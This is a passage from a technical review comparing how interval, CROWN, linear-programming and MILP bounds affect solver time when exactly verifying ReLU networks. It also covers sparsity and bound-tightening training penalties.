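| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Same constant in both inequalities | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The first two rows show that the interval stage more than halves the time for computing the bounds and barely changes the solving time.

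The third version computes the bounds once, for all valid images, and reuses them. That computation took 3,593 seconds, which is not included in the table. It would add about 0.4 seconds per image if spread over the 10,000 test images. Reusing the bounds therefore saves about 1.5 seconds of bounding per image, but the solver then takes 700 times as long. The median number of nodes per image rose from 0 to 65, so a few hard images do not explain the slowdown.

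Using the same constant in both big-M inequalities slowed the solver even more, but 97% of the extra time went into computing the bounds. The linear programs that bound one layer contain the encoding of the layers before it, so a weaker encoding leaves more neurons to bound. The programs must also have become much harder to solve. Interval arithmetic is exact for the 3,136 neurons of the first layer, so at most about 3,400 linear programs remain per image. Solving them took 4,465 seconds, an average of at least 1.3 seconds each, while the full method solves all of its linear programs in 3.4 seconds.

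The full method needed about ten hours for the whole test set. At the speeds in the table, the version with bounds over all valid images would need almost a week, and the version with symmetric constants about a year and a half.

None of the four versions used interval bounds alone, so the experiment does not measure how much the linear programs shortened the search. It also covers only one network, trained in a way that makes linear programming bounds tight. Tjeng and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how much faster their verifier was than earlier MILP verifiers, whose code was not public. They expected it to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's, which used bounds covering all valid inputs. But Fischetti and Jo computed those bounds with MILPs, which none of the four versions did.

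### From intervals to MILPs on the same problems

Zhao and colleagues ran a MILP solver with interval bounds alone. On the 85 competition problems described earlier, they allowed each of five bounding methods a total of 20 minutes per problem to compute the bounds and solve the problem. Their programs minimize a margin that is negative only at a counterexample. The "relaxed minimum" column gives the LP relaxation's lower limit on this margin. A limit of zero or more proves the property without a search.

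| Bounds from | Neurons settled | Average range | Relaxed minimum | Solved | Bounds | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 122 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 3.5 s | 708.6 s |
| CROWN | 454 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 3.5 s | 345.9 s |
| α-CROWN | 487 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 4.9 s | 340.7 s |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 654 | 12.9 | −0.6 | 79 | 121.2 s | 81.1 s |
| MILPs with a rolling horizon | 654 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 90.2 s | 64.7 s |

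Replacing intervals with CROWN solved 25 more problems, and computing the bounds took about 3.5 seconds with either method, the same to a hundredth of a second. CROWN does hundreds of times more arithmetic on such networks, so most of that time probably went into loading the network and starting the graphics processor. For a verifier that already has a graphics processor, switching to CROWN therefore adds almost no time. Using MILP bounds solved another 17 or 18 problems and cut the solving time by a further factor of four to five, but the bounds took 25 to 35 times as long to compute.

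Rolling-horizon bounds also let the solver settle, within five minutes, one problem that no exact verifier in the competition had solved.

Zhao and colleagues report that the rolling horizon is 2.2 times as fast as the CROWN-based methods, which agrees with the table. They also report that it is 1.25 times as fast as MILPs that include all earlier layers, but their average times of 202.3 and 154.9 seconds give a ratio of 1.31.

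These speedups depend heavily on the time limit. The averages are consistent with counting every timed-out problem as 1,200 seconds. If so, the 23 problems that timed out with CROWN bounds account for 325 seconds of the 349-second average for CROWN. If the limit were one hour and no more problems were solved, the rolling horizon would be 3.4 times as fast instead of 2.2. With a very short limit, the order reverses because the rolling horizon spends an average of 90 seconds before the final solve. Zhao and colleagues' plot shows intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN ahead at small time budgets.

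Under the same assumption, the average time on the problems each method solved is about 10 seconds for α-CROWN, 34 for CROWN and 90 for the rolling horizon. With fast bounds, the solver usually finished quickly or not at all. A verifier could therefore try CROWN bounds for a minute and compute MILP bounds only for the remaining problems.

### One graphics processor against 512 threads

Zhao and colleagues computed the interval and CROWN bounds on a single graphics processor and the MILP bounds on up to 512 processor threads. At 90 seconds per problem, the MILP bounds alone took up to 13 thread-hours. If the time scaled inversely with the number of threads, a machine with 32 threads would need 24 minutes for the same work and run out of time before starting the final solve.

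The problems differ in difficulty, so some would still finish. But the difference between 62 and 80 solved problems reflects both the tightness of the bounds and the amount of hardware. A fairer test would give every method the same compute budget, for example by running the CROWN version on the 512 threads to search many subproblems in parallel.

The comparison omits linear programs, which Tjeng and colleagues used. Linear programs usually give tighter bounds than α-CROWN, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the 0/1 variables and how much a linear program would have achieved without them. Zhao and colleagues also dropped five of the library's 90 problems because the α-CROWN software returned errors on them.

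### How depth changes the answer

Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared bounds computed with linear programs and MILPs to a "naive" bound that needs no solver. They trained 96 fully connected digit classifiers, covering four architectures, two kinds of weight penalty at three strengths each, and four thresholds for deleting small weights.

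The naive bound gives every neuron in a layer the same range, [−B, B]. B is the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron in the layer, multiplied by the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest absolute bias.

In the small network from the earlier sections, the first layer gets B = 2, the same bound that interval arithmetic gives. In the second layer, the largest sum of absolute weights is 2, the largest upper bound is 2 and the largest absolute bias is 3.5, so B = 7.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−3.5, 0.5] and [−1, 3] for that layer's two neurons. With the naive constants, the relaxed maximum of y rises from 2.625 to 8.25.

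The naive bound gives a range that is symmetric around zero, which can never prove a neuron stable, so it removes no 0/1 variables. The bound is much less like interval arithmetic than like the symmetric constants that Tjeng and colleagues found to make verification very slow.

For the verification test, Badilla and colleagues used one network of each architecture and ten images, one per digit, at ε = 0.18. The solver had one hour for each of the resulting 40 problems. It solved the most to optimality with MILP bounds, followed by bounds from linear programs and then naive bounds. When a problem counted as solved once the solver was within 1% of the optimum, linear programs did best overall, and Badilla and colleagues recommend them as a rule of thumb.

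The results also depended on the architecture:

- On the shallower networks, all three kinds of bound brought the solver within 1% of the optimum.
- With two hidden layers of 800 neurons, linear programs beat MILPs.
- On the deepest networks, MILP bounds were best.

The naive bound is loose but did surprisingly well on shallow networks, probably because the solver tightened it. Gurobi propagates ranges through the constraints before it searches, and in a shallow network this may recover most of what interval arithmetic would have found. Interval bounds are never looser than naive ones, so they should be good enough wherever naive bounds are. The test is weaker evidence about deep networks, where interval bounds could be considerably tighter than naive ones and still much looser than bounds from linear programs.

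Two choices in the design favour slow bounding methods. First, the one-hour limit covers only the final solve, and the solver could spend up to another hour on each bound. This makes the linear programs' win on the 800-neuron layers more convincing and the MILPs' win on the deepest networks less convincing. Second, the solver looks for the optimum, although a verifier needs only the sign of the worst margin, which is often clear long before the solver has the exact value.

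Depth also widens the gap between the bounds from linear programs and those from MILPs, with the relative difference growing exponentially from layer to layer. Over the 96 networks, the linear programs' bounds were still very close to the MILP bounds. In the worst case, a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, they were twice as large.

### Networks that run several times in a row

A controller that acts repeatedly produces a very deep verification problem even if its network is small. The network picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the network picks again, so four time steps put four copies of the network in series. Sosnin and Tsay studied networks that imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimizing a forecast of the system.

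The experiment used 100 trained networks with six layers of 10 neurons each and 100 with a single layer of 60. For each network, the solver had to find how far the state can move in a random direction after four steps. The final solve had a one-hour limit.

| Bounds from | Six layers: bounds | Solving | Solved | One layer: bounds | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 | 0.03 s | 63 s |
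| CROWN | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 | 0.5 s | 76 s |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 82 | 4.0 s | 50 s |
| Linear programs, big-M | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 | 3.6 s | 44 s |
| Linear programs, four groups | 85 s | 272 s | 96 | 36 s | 30 s |
| MILPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 | 431 s | 7.8 s |

The solver finished all 100 problems on the single-layer networks with every method. "Four groups" is the partitioned encoding described earlier, which tightens the linear programs by splitting each weighted sum into four parts.

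On the six-layer networks, the LP relaxation was off by an average of 2.2 million percent with interval bounds and 40 percent with MILP bounds. MILP bounds made the final solve about 170 times faster, but they took 19 minutes to compute. For one direction, linear programs with four groups had the shortest total time, about six minutes.

But to enclose the set of reachable states, the verifier usually must solve the same program for many directions, and the bounds stay valid for all of them. Based on the averages in the table, MILP bounds become the fastest choice from the fourth direction for the six-layer networks and from the nineteenth for the single-layer ones. These break-even points are rough because Sosnin and Tsay averaged the solving times only over problems that every method solved, which leaves out at least 27 of the 100 hardest six-layer cases. Tight bounds probably have a larger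 advantage on such problems.

Tighter bounds helped much less in Sosnin and Tsay's second task, where the solver looked for the largest difference between the network and the controller it imitates. For the six-layer networks, MILP bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute. They raised the number of solved problems from 67 to 73 and cut the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay point out that most of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the original controller, which tighter bounds on the network don't change.

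### Where the crossover falls

Grimstad and Andersson measured how the best method changes with problem size. They trained pairs of networks to approximate quadratic functions with one to six inputs. The solver then minimized one network's output while holding the other's at a fixed value. The program has the same encoding as in verification, although the task is different. They used five problems of each size, with 600 seconds for computing bounds and solving combined. Each cell gives the average time for bounds plus the average time for solving.

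| Inputs | Hidden neurons per network | Intervals | Linear programs | MILPs, 1 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 0.07 + 0.42 s | 0.29 + 0.30 s | 3.8 + 0.24 s |
| 4 | 70 | 0.08 + 3.5 s | 0.40 + 1.6 s | 7.7 + 1.2 s |
| 5 | 110 | 0.16 + 204 s | 2.3 + 138 s | 96 + 13 s |
| 6 | 160 | 0.29 + 433 s | 6.0 + 295 s | 196 + 78 s |

The solving time falls from left to right in every row. With up to three inputs, it is so short even with interval bounds that tighter bounds take longer to compute than they save, so intervals are fastest overall. Linear programs are fastest overall at four inputs, and MILPs at five and six. At six inputs, the solver finished all five problems with MILP bounds, three with linear programs and two with intervals.

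Grimstad and Andersson then tried a practical problem, planning oil production from eight wells. Ten networks replaced a simulator of the wells and pipelines, and the program had 536 binary variables. The solver had an hour once the bounds were ready. With shallow networks and interval bounds, it could not rule out a plan 7.5% better than the best one it had found. Computing bounds with MILPs over the complete networks took ten minutes, and the solver then finished in 20 seconds.

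With deeper networks, the solver found no valid plan within the hour using bounds from intervals, linear programs or MILPs over the earlier layers. Computing bounds with MILPs over the complete networks, limited to 60 seconds each, took 59 minutes, and the final solve then took 57 seconds. Without the limit, computing the bounds took almost three hours and the final solve took 5 seconds. Saving 52 seconds per solve would make up for the extra 110 minutes only after about 130 solves with the same bounds.

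These MILPs suit the planning problem unusually well because it fixes the pressure at the end of each pipeline. A MILP over the complete network can use those fixed pressures to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, which the other methods mostly cannot do. The gain would probably be smaller in verification, where problems rarely constrain the output so tightly.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* has the largest sample, 1,080 networks whose outputs Gurobi minimized with a limit of 300 seconds each. With constants from linear programs, Gurobi took 57% as long as with interval constants, on a geometric average over the networks it solved both ways. The proportion of stable neurons rose by 5.5 percentage points, but the number of networks solved rose only from 911 to 912.

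The two results are compatible because solving times in such experiments range from fractions of a second to far beyond any time limit, so a speed-up of less than two brings very few more problems within the limit. For comparison, training with a small L1 penalty of 10⁻⁵ on the weights cut the solving time to 11% of its previous value and raised the number of solved networks from 151 to 352 out of 360.

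### Tighter bounds, fewer solved problems

In several of these experiments, a method with tighter bounds did worse. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, α-CROWN's lower bound was on average half as far as CROWN's from the value needed for a proof, but α-CROWN solved one problem fewer. Using MILPs over all earlier layers gave a much better relaxed minimum than the rolling horizon, −0.6 against −24.8, but also solved one problem fewer. In Sosnin and Tsay's four-step task, the solver solved three fewer problems with CROWN than with interval arithmetic on the six-layer networks, and it was slower with CROWN on the single-layer ones.

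Smaller big-M constants never weaken the relaxation at the root, but they don't guarantee a smaller search tree. Changing the constants changes the relaxed solutions, which influence which neuron the solver splits on next. Looser constants can therefore produce a smaller tree if they happen to lead to better early splits.

The explanation is simpler for MILPs over all earlier layers. Their bounds took 31 seconds longer to compute than the rolling horizon's, and that time counted toward the same 20 minutes. For CROWN, another reason may be that its range for an individual neuron can be looser than the interval range, even if it is tighter on average. Sosnin and Tsay tested each method separately and did not intersect the two ranges.

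Grimstad and Andersson saw a larger reversal in the oil problem with shallow networks. One of their procedures adds relaxed versions of the later layers to the MILPs over the earlier ones, so without time limits its bounds are at least as tight as those from the earlier layers alone. With these bounds, the solver still had a gap of 15.5% after an hour, twice the gap with plain intervals. With bounds from the earlier layers alone, it solved the problem in 40 minutes. This was a single problem, and a different random seed might have reversed the order again.

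A difference of one to four solved problems in a hundred could come from lucky splits, so it is weak evidence that one method is better. The increases from 37 to 62 solved problems and from 76 to 100 are far too large to come from luck.

### Agreements, clashes and confounds

In all six studies, tighter bounds usually meant a shorter final solve or more solved problems. On Grimstad and Andersson's smallest problems, which the solver finished in under a second, interval bounds were still the fastest choice overall. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* did not test MILP bounds, arguing that the MILPs quickly take more time than they save, but Zhao and colleagues found that they saved more time than they took.

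Both can be right, because whether MILP bounds are worth computing depends on how long the solver would otherwise take. They are worthwhile if the final solve would run for many minutes or never finish, if many processors can share the work, or if many solves reuse the bounds. None of these conditions holds for a small network that the solver handles in seconds.

A second disagreement is about which layers should get the tightest bounding methods. Badilla and colleagues suggest naive bounds for the first layers, linear programs for the middle and MILPs for the deepest layers, where linear programs give the loosest bounds. Sosnin and Tsay suggest the reverse, with tight methods early and fast ones later. MILPs for early layers are small, and a tight early bound improves every bound computed after it, but this order leaves the loosest method for the layers where looseness grows fastest. Neither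 group tested its suggestion, and a comparison on the same networks would be easy to run.

Whether α-CROWN or linear programming works better depends on hardware. On Sosnin and Tsay's six-layer controllers, linear programs took 9 seconds and gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN, which took 65 seconds. They ran both on CPUs and say that a GPU makes little difference for networks this small. On Zhao and colleagues' larger classifiers, α-CROWN took 5 seconds on a GPU, while solving more than a thousand linear programs per problem would probably have taken much longer.

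The solver's influence is the hardest to remove. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that global solvers combine several of their own bound-tightening strategies with other heuristics. A run labelled "interval bounds" therefore measures the combined effect of the intervals and the solver's own tightening and heuristics. Grimstad and Andersson suspect that this is why intervals did so well on their smallest networks. The six groups used Gurobi releases from 2017 to version 11, and each release may tighten bounds differently, so results from one study may not carry over to another.

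The groups also differed in whether they counted the time spent computing bounds toward the time limit. Zhao and colleagues did, while Badilla and colleagues did not. Averages over problems that every method solved, as in Sosnin and Tsay's tables, leave out the problems on which tight bounds matter most. Averages that count each timeout as the full time limit depend on the limit chosen. Comparing the number of problems solved within a stated total time avoids both distortions, if the hardware is the same.

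Newer work has replaced intervals with tighter bounds without repeating these comparisons. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), a method for verifying systems controlled by neural networks, describes how MILP encodings in its field went from interval arithmetic to a tighter layer-by-layer method and then to CROWN. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) lists many further techniques, including bounds that cover several neurons jointly. Of these, the six groups timed only adjustable slopes, in the form of α-CROWN. They also did not test any bounding method inside a verifier that updates its bounds after each split, where loose initial bounds may matter less because the search can tighten them.

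## When interval bounds are enough

Slower bounds are worth computing when the interval bounds are far from the true ranges, or when only a tighter method can show that a neuron's input stays on one side of zero. For some neurons, though, interval arithmetic already gives the true range, so no solver can improve on it. For others, the interval is too wide but still lies on one side of zero, which is enough to remove the neuron's 0/1 variable.

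### When an interval is exact

Interval arithmetic bounds a weighted sum by adding the worst case of every term. The bound is exact if a single input produces all these worst cases.

In the small network, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], both h1 and h2 range over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for h1 − h2. This interval is exact because the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the input (1, −1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 2.

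For the sum h1 + h2, the interval is [0, 4], twice as wide as the true range found earlier. The sum could equal 4 only if h1 = h2 = 2, but h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

The difference arises because ReLU replaces negative values with 0. This makes h2 equal to 0 on the half of the square where x1 ≤ x2, and the corner that maximizes h1 can easily lie in that half. A neuron usually reaches its largest output at only one corner, and two neurons rarely reach theirs at the same corner.

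The interval of a neuron in a deeper layer is exact if, for each input, all paths from that input to the neuron have the same sign, where a path's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. If all the paths from an input are positive, raising that input never lowers a term of the neuron's sum, because terms with positive weights come from neurons that rise with the input and terms with negative weights come from neurons that fall. The reverse holds if all the paths are negative, so one corner of the box puts every term at its worst case. In a network without negative weights, for example, the upper bounds are the values the network computes at the corner where every input is at its maximum.

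The rule is sufficient but not necessary. x1 reaches h1 − h2 along one positive and one negative path, but the interval is still exact because of the cut-off at 0.

Few useful networks satisfy the rule throughout. If a neuron satisfies it, its value either never decreases or never increases as any one input grows, but a digit classifier needs scores that respond to a pixel differently depending on the neighbouring pixels. Beyond the first layer, the practical question is usually how loose the interval bounds are.

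### Shallow networks

When a network has one hidden layer and the input region is a box, the interval bounds of all hidden neurons are exact, so they give the verifier the tightest possible big-M constants. Tjeng and colleagues verified such a network, a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs. About 60% of its neurons remained unstable, and because the intervals are exact, each of these neurons is on for some inputs in the box and off for others.

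The search was still slow and reached the time limit on about one image in six. Exact constants remove every avoidable 0/1 variable, but they do not shorten the search if many neurons actually change state.

Intervals loosen quickly as layers are added. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares networks of similar size but different shapes, trained to imitate the same function of two variables. At about 200,000 parameters, the networks had two layers of 455 neurons, six of 199 or twenty of 102. In the twenty-layer network, the average interval was about 10¹⁰ wide over the function's whole domain. The two-layer networks had narrower intervals than the deeper ones at every size, and the solver minimized their outputs fastest.

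The networks differ in size as well as depth. The twenty-layer network has 2,040 neurons and the two-layer one has 910, so the deeper network starts with more than twice as many 0/1 variables. Shallow networks could also be slow to solve, since unpruned networks increasingly hit the two-hour limit from about 50,000 parameters upwards.

### Small regions

Intervals also become good enough if the region is small. Take a box of radius ε around the input (0.75, 0) in the small network. At the centre, p1 and p2 are 0.75 and q2 is 0.5. As long as ε is at most 0.375, interval arithmetic proves that p1 and p2 are never negative, and it gives q2 a radius of 4ε. The true radius is 2ε, because with both first-layer neurons on, q2 = 2·x1 − 1. How much the extra width matters depends on ε:

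- Up to ε = 0.125, the interval for q2 stays at or above 0. It is twice too wide, but it proves that the neuron is on, and a tighter range would not simplify the neuron's encoding.
- Between 0.125 and 0.25, the neuron is still always on, but the interval includes negative values. A verifier with interval bounds keeps a 0/1 variable that it does not need.
- Above 0.25, the neuron really changes state. Every method needs the 0/1 variable, and the intervals only make its constants larger than necessary.

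The same happens in any ReLU network, because the intervals shrink with the box. If no pre-activation is 0 at the centre, interval arithmetic proves every neuron active or inactive once ε is small enough. The network is then linear on the box, and the program contains no 0/1 variables.

In a deep network, ε may have to be tiny for interval bounds to be enough. With 50 inputs per neuron and an average absolute weight of 0.1, as in the earlier estimate, the first layer's radius is 5ε. If about half of the neurons in each layer are off, each further layer multiplies the radius by 2.5, so it is about 19,000ε in the tenth layer. At ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic would prove that a neuron there is always on or always off only if its pre-activation at the centre were at least about 1,900 away from zero.

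A verifier can test, without calling a solver, whether interval bounds leave it with more 0/1 variables than necessary. It runs a batch of random inputs from the box through the network and marks every neuron that is active on some inputs and inactive on others, since no valid bounds can fix the state of those neurons. If interval arithmetic leaves only the marked neurons unfixed, tighter bounds could shrink the big-M constants but could not remove a variable. If it leaves others unfixed, the test is inconclusive, because random inputs from a box with hundreds of dimensions rarely bring a neuron close to its minimum or maximum pre-activation. Choosing inputs by gradient steps on a neuron's pre-activation would find more of the neurons that change state.

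### Sparse weights

Zero weights could tighten interval bounds in two ways. Each one removes a term from the radius |W|r, and neurons with fewer inputs have fewer in common. If the neurons feeding a weighted sum share no inputs, they vary independently over a box, and the interval of the sum is exact.

Tjeng and colleagues tested sparsity on the 500-ReLU network, where many weights were already close to zero. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the others to keep the sum of the layer's absolute weights the same. In every row below the first, they also zeroed a quarter of the output layer's weights. The third column gives the lower and upper limits that the verifier proved for the share of test images whose box at ε = 0.1 contains a misclassified image.

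| Hidden-layer weights zeroed | Test error | Images open to attack | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s | 16.5% |
| 50% | 4.22% | 14.60–25.25% | 196 s | 10.7% |
| 80% | 4.22% | 15.03–18.26% | 70 s | 3.2% |
| 90% | 4.93% | 17.97–18.76% | 22 s | 0.8% |

Zeroing 80% of the weights hardly changed the test error and made verification more than four times faster. At 90%, verification was 14 times faster than for the original network, but the test error rose by three quarters of a percentage point and at least 17.97% of the images were vulnerable to attack. The original network may have been more or less robust than the 90% version, since the solver left a sixth of the original's images undecided.

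Tighter intervals do not explain this speed-up. The network has one hidden layer, so its hidden bounds were exact before and after. The rescaling also kept the total absolute weight constant, which leaves the intervals about as wide on average if the pixels have similar ranges. Skipping the rescaling would have made the intervals narrower, but Tjeng and colleagues found that it made no appreciable difference to the times. They suggest that the speed-up came from the program having fewer terms and from its coefficients covering a smaller range of sizes, which avoids numerical trouble in the solver.

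In deeper networks, where intervals are not exact, sparsity should also narrow the constants. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* offers a proof that setting weights to zero, with all other weights fixed, never widens an interval anywhere in the network. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so setting a weight to zero can only reduce it. ReLU never makes an interval wider, so the reduction should carry over to the next layer.

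The second part is false because a narrower interval can lie in a different place. Suppose a neuron computes x1 − x2 with x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [2, 3]. Its interval is [−4, −1], so it is always off and outputs 0. Removing the weight on x2 changes the interval to [−1, 1], which is narrower but straddles zero. The neuron now needs a 0/1 variable and its output ranges over [0, 1], which widens every interval in the next layer that depends on it.

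The claim holds if every deleted weight multiplies a quantity whose range includes 0. The range of the deleted term then already included 0, so the new interval lies inside the old one. ReLU and later layers preserve this nesting. The range of a hidden neuron's output includes 0 unless its bounds prove that the output is always positive.

Deleting weights on inputs is more of a problem in robustness verification. At ε = 0.1, a black pixel ranges over [0, 0.1], which includes 0, but a pixel of brightness 0.8 ranges over [0.7, 0.9]. Deleting a weight on the bright pixel shifts the neuron's whole interval and can make a stable neuron unstable. A designer could prevent this by adding the weight times 0.8 to the neuron's bias, but the right correction depends on the image.

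In the experiments, interval widths fell steadily as sparsity rose, for all network shapes, sizes and pruning methods, even though the researchers retrained the networks after pruning, a step the proof does not cover. The largest effect came from a penalty that drives all of a neuron's weights towards zero together during training. With 60% of the neurons removed, it cut the average interval width by up to ten orders of magnitude.

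This method also made the largest networks solvable within two hours at 60% sparsity. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights required 80% sparsity for the same result, and removing individual weights required 99%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from narrower intervals, because pruning also removes 0/1 variables. At 60% sparsity, the two neuron-removing methods eliminated 56% to 74% of these variables on the networks for which the study lists the counts.

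The loss of accuracy depended on the network. For the smallest deep networks, removing 99% of the weights raised the average percentage error by up to 70 points. On a model of a chemical plant, the solver took seconds or less with sufficiently pruned versions of the larger networks, and their errors were mostly below 1%.

### Training on the interval bounds

A designer can also train the network to have tight intervals, instead of removing weights afterwards. The interval formulas consist only of sums, products and maxima, so gradient-based training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out that this requires only one extra pass of interval arithmetic per training step.

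Gowal and colleagues apply the idea to a classifier's outputs. They take the lower interval bound for the true label's score and the upper bound for every other score, and train the network to predict the right label even with these worst-case scores. This improves the bound on the final answer, and hidden intervals matter only as far as they affect that bound.

An exact verifier also benefits when hidden neurons are stable. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested adding a penalty to training that increases the number of stable neurons, and Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and others then proposed one. Tsay restates it as −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron. If a neuron is stable, l·u is positive or zero and the penalty is between −1 and about −0.76. If l and u have opposite signs and are large in magnitude, the penalty approaches 1. According to Tsay, the penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons in networks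 trained on attack images and made MILP verification considerably faster.

Tsay proposes two alternatives. One is the average interval width u − l, which directly limits the big-M constants. The other is the distance the interval has to move before the neuron is stable, which is the smaller of −l and u, or zero if the neuron is already stable. The table compares the penalties for the small network on the full square. The last column gives the slope of the tanh penalty, which determines how strongly training pushes l·u upwards.

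| Neuron | Interval | Width | Distance to stability | Tanh penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 | [−2, 2] | 4 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| q1 | [−3.5, 0.5] | 4 | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.60 |
| q2 | [−1, 3] | 4 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.07 |

The tanh penalty pushes q1 about 60 times harder than p1 and p2, because the penalty is nearly flat wherever l·u is far below zero. For a neuron with the range [−100, 100], the push is almost zero. In a deep network with wide intervals, this penalty may have little effect on the neurons that need it most. The distance penalty pushes every unstable neuron equally hard.

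Tsay compared the penalties on networks with two, three and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to imitate functions of two variables. Gurobi then minimized each network's output over the function's whole domain, with a limit of 30 minutes. Without a penalty, it consistently ran out of time on the five-layer networks. On the two simpler functions, the width penalty at a strength of 10⁻³ reduced the unstable neurons in the three-layer networks from all 75 to between 32 and 43. Most solves on these functions then took less than a second. Overall, the penalties made the solver up to four orders of magnitude faster. The tanh penalty did consistently worse than the distance penalty, which Tsay attributes to its weaker gradients.

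Accuracy dropped only slightly when the width penalty was weak. The table shows the test error with the penalty as a multiple of the error without it, averaged over three functions.

| Penalty strength | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 10⁻² | 3.15 | 4.77 | 11.04 |

At the weakest setting, the width penalty improved accuracy, though Tsay does not claim that this holds in general. Training with it took about 1.4 to 2.5 times as long. An L1 penalty on the weights raised the error by a factor of 4.5 to 33 at a strength of 10⁻⁴, but the comparison is unfair because the L1 penalty sums over all the weights, while the width penalty averages over neurons. The L1 penalty is therefore much stronger at the same strength value.

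Tightening bounds does not necessarily make neurons stable. Tsay also penalized the gap between the LP relaxation and the network's true output at individual training inputs. On its own, this penalty nearly eliminated the gap but did not reduce the number of unstable neurons, and it made training about 5 to 10 times slower. Combined with the width penalty, it gave the fastest solves in most settings where the optimum stayed accurate.

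These networks have at most 125 hidden neurons, and the task is to minimize a function, not to prove that a label stays the same. The experiments show that training can make interval constants good enough for an exact solver, but not that the method scales to image classifiers.

### Stabilizing neurons after training

A designer who cannot retrain a network can change a few of its biases. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, run sample inputs through a trained network and find neurons that stay in the same state for at least 90% of them. They lower the bias of a neuron that is almost always off until it is off for every sample, then delete it. They raise the bias of one that is almost always on and fix its 0/1 variable at 1. They adjust the next layer's biases to offset the average error. On a planning problem for aviation fuel production,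 this reduced computing time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference.

This carries two risks in verification. First, a proof about the modified network may not hold for the original, so the designer has to deploy the modified one. Second, a neuron that is on for every sample may still be off elsewhere in the region. Fixing its variable at 1 excludes every input where q is negative, which can produce a false proof, just as an invalid big-M constant can. A verifier may fix the variable only if valid bounds, such as interval bounds, give l ≥ 0 after the bias shift.

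### What exact search adds to a certificate

Some training methods already produce a proof for many inputs, so an exact verifier only needs to handle the rest. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much an exact verifier adds for the small convolutional digit classifier. They had four copies of the network, each trained for a different radius. Training minimized a linear programming bound rather than an interval bound, but the exact verifier still only needs to handle the inputs that this bound leaves unproved. Tjeng and colleagues again computed the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and then linear programs.

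| Radius ε | Test error | Unstable ReLUs | Always on | Error by certificate | Exact error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 121 | 1,553 | 5.82% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 116 | 3,203 | 17.50% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 151 | 3,991 | 35.03% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 173 | 4,353 | 62.49% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |

"Error by certificate" is the share of test images that the training bound could not prove robust, and "exact error" is the share whose box actually contains a misclassified image.

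At ε = 0.1, an attack and the certificate settled all but 1.71% of the images, and an exact search proved most of the rest robust. At ε = 0.4, the attack and the certificate left 23.27% unsettled. The exact search proved 13.51% of all images robust and found counterexamples for another 9.76%. It settled far more images at the larger radius and took only slightly longer.

Verification stayed fast because training kept the number of unstable neurons low. When the radius quadrupled, that number rose only from 121 to 173 of 4,804. The kind of stability changed, however. At ε = 0.4, 91% of the neurons were always on in the box around an average image, so the network was almost linear there. That makes bounding easy but limits how sharply the network can respond to changes in the image, which may partly explain why it misclassified a quarter of the unperturbed test images.

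The same measurement on networks trained with interval bounds would show how much the search adds to the interval certificate. On any fixed network, a certificate from linear programs is at least as strong as one from intervals, so the search can add at least as much to the interval certificate as to the linear programming one. But a network trained on its own interval bounds adapts to them, so the difference could be small.

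### Just beyond the trained radius

A network trained to be stable in a box of one size may not be stable in a slightly larger one. Tjeng and colleagues took three networks trained to be robust at ε = 0.1 and counted the neurons they could not prove stable with their bounds as the box grew. The count rose for all three networks, and in the small convolutional network it rose abruptly beyond ε = 0.102, 2% above the training radius.

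Such a jump is plausible for a network trained to minimize a bound at one fixed radius. Training encourages neuron ranges that exclude zero at ε = 0.1, but not any margin beyond that. Many neurons can then end up barely stable, and a small increase in ε makes them unstable together.

The other two networks showed no jump. One is the 500-ReLU network, trained on a semidefinite bound. The other has two layers of 200 neurons and was trained on attack images within 0.15 of the originals. Because that training extended past ε = 0.1, a jump there would be surprising. Tjeng and colleagues say that adversarial training alone makes many more neurons stable, but they also trained this network with an L1 penalty on its first layer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

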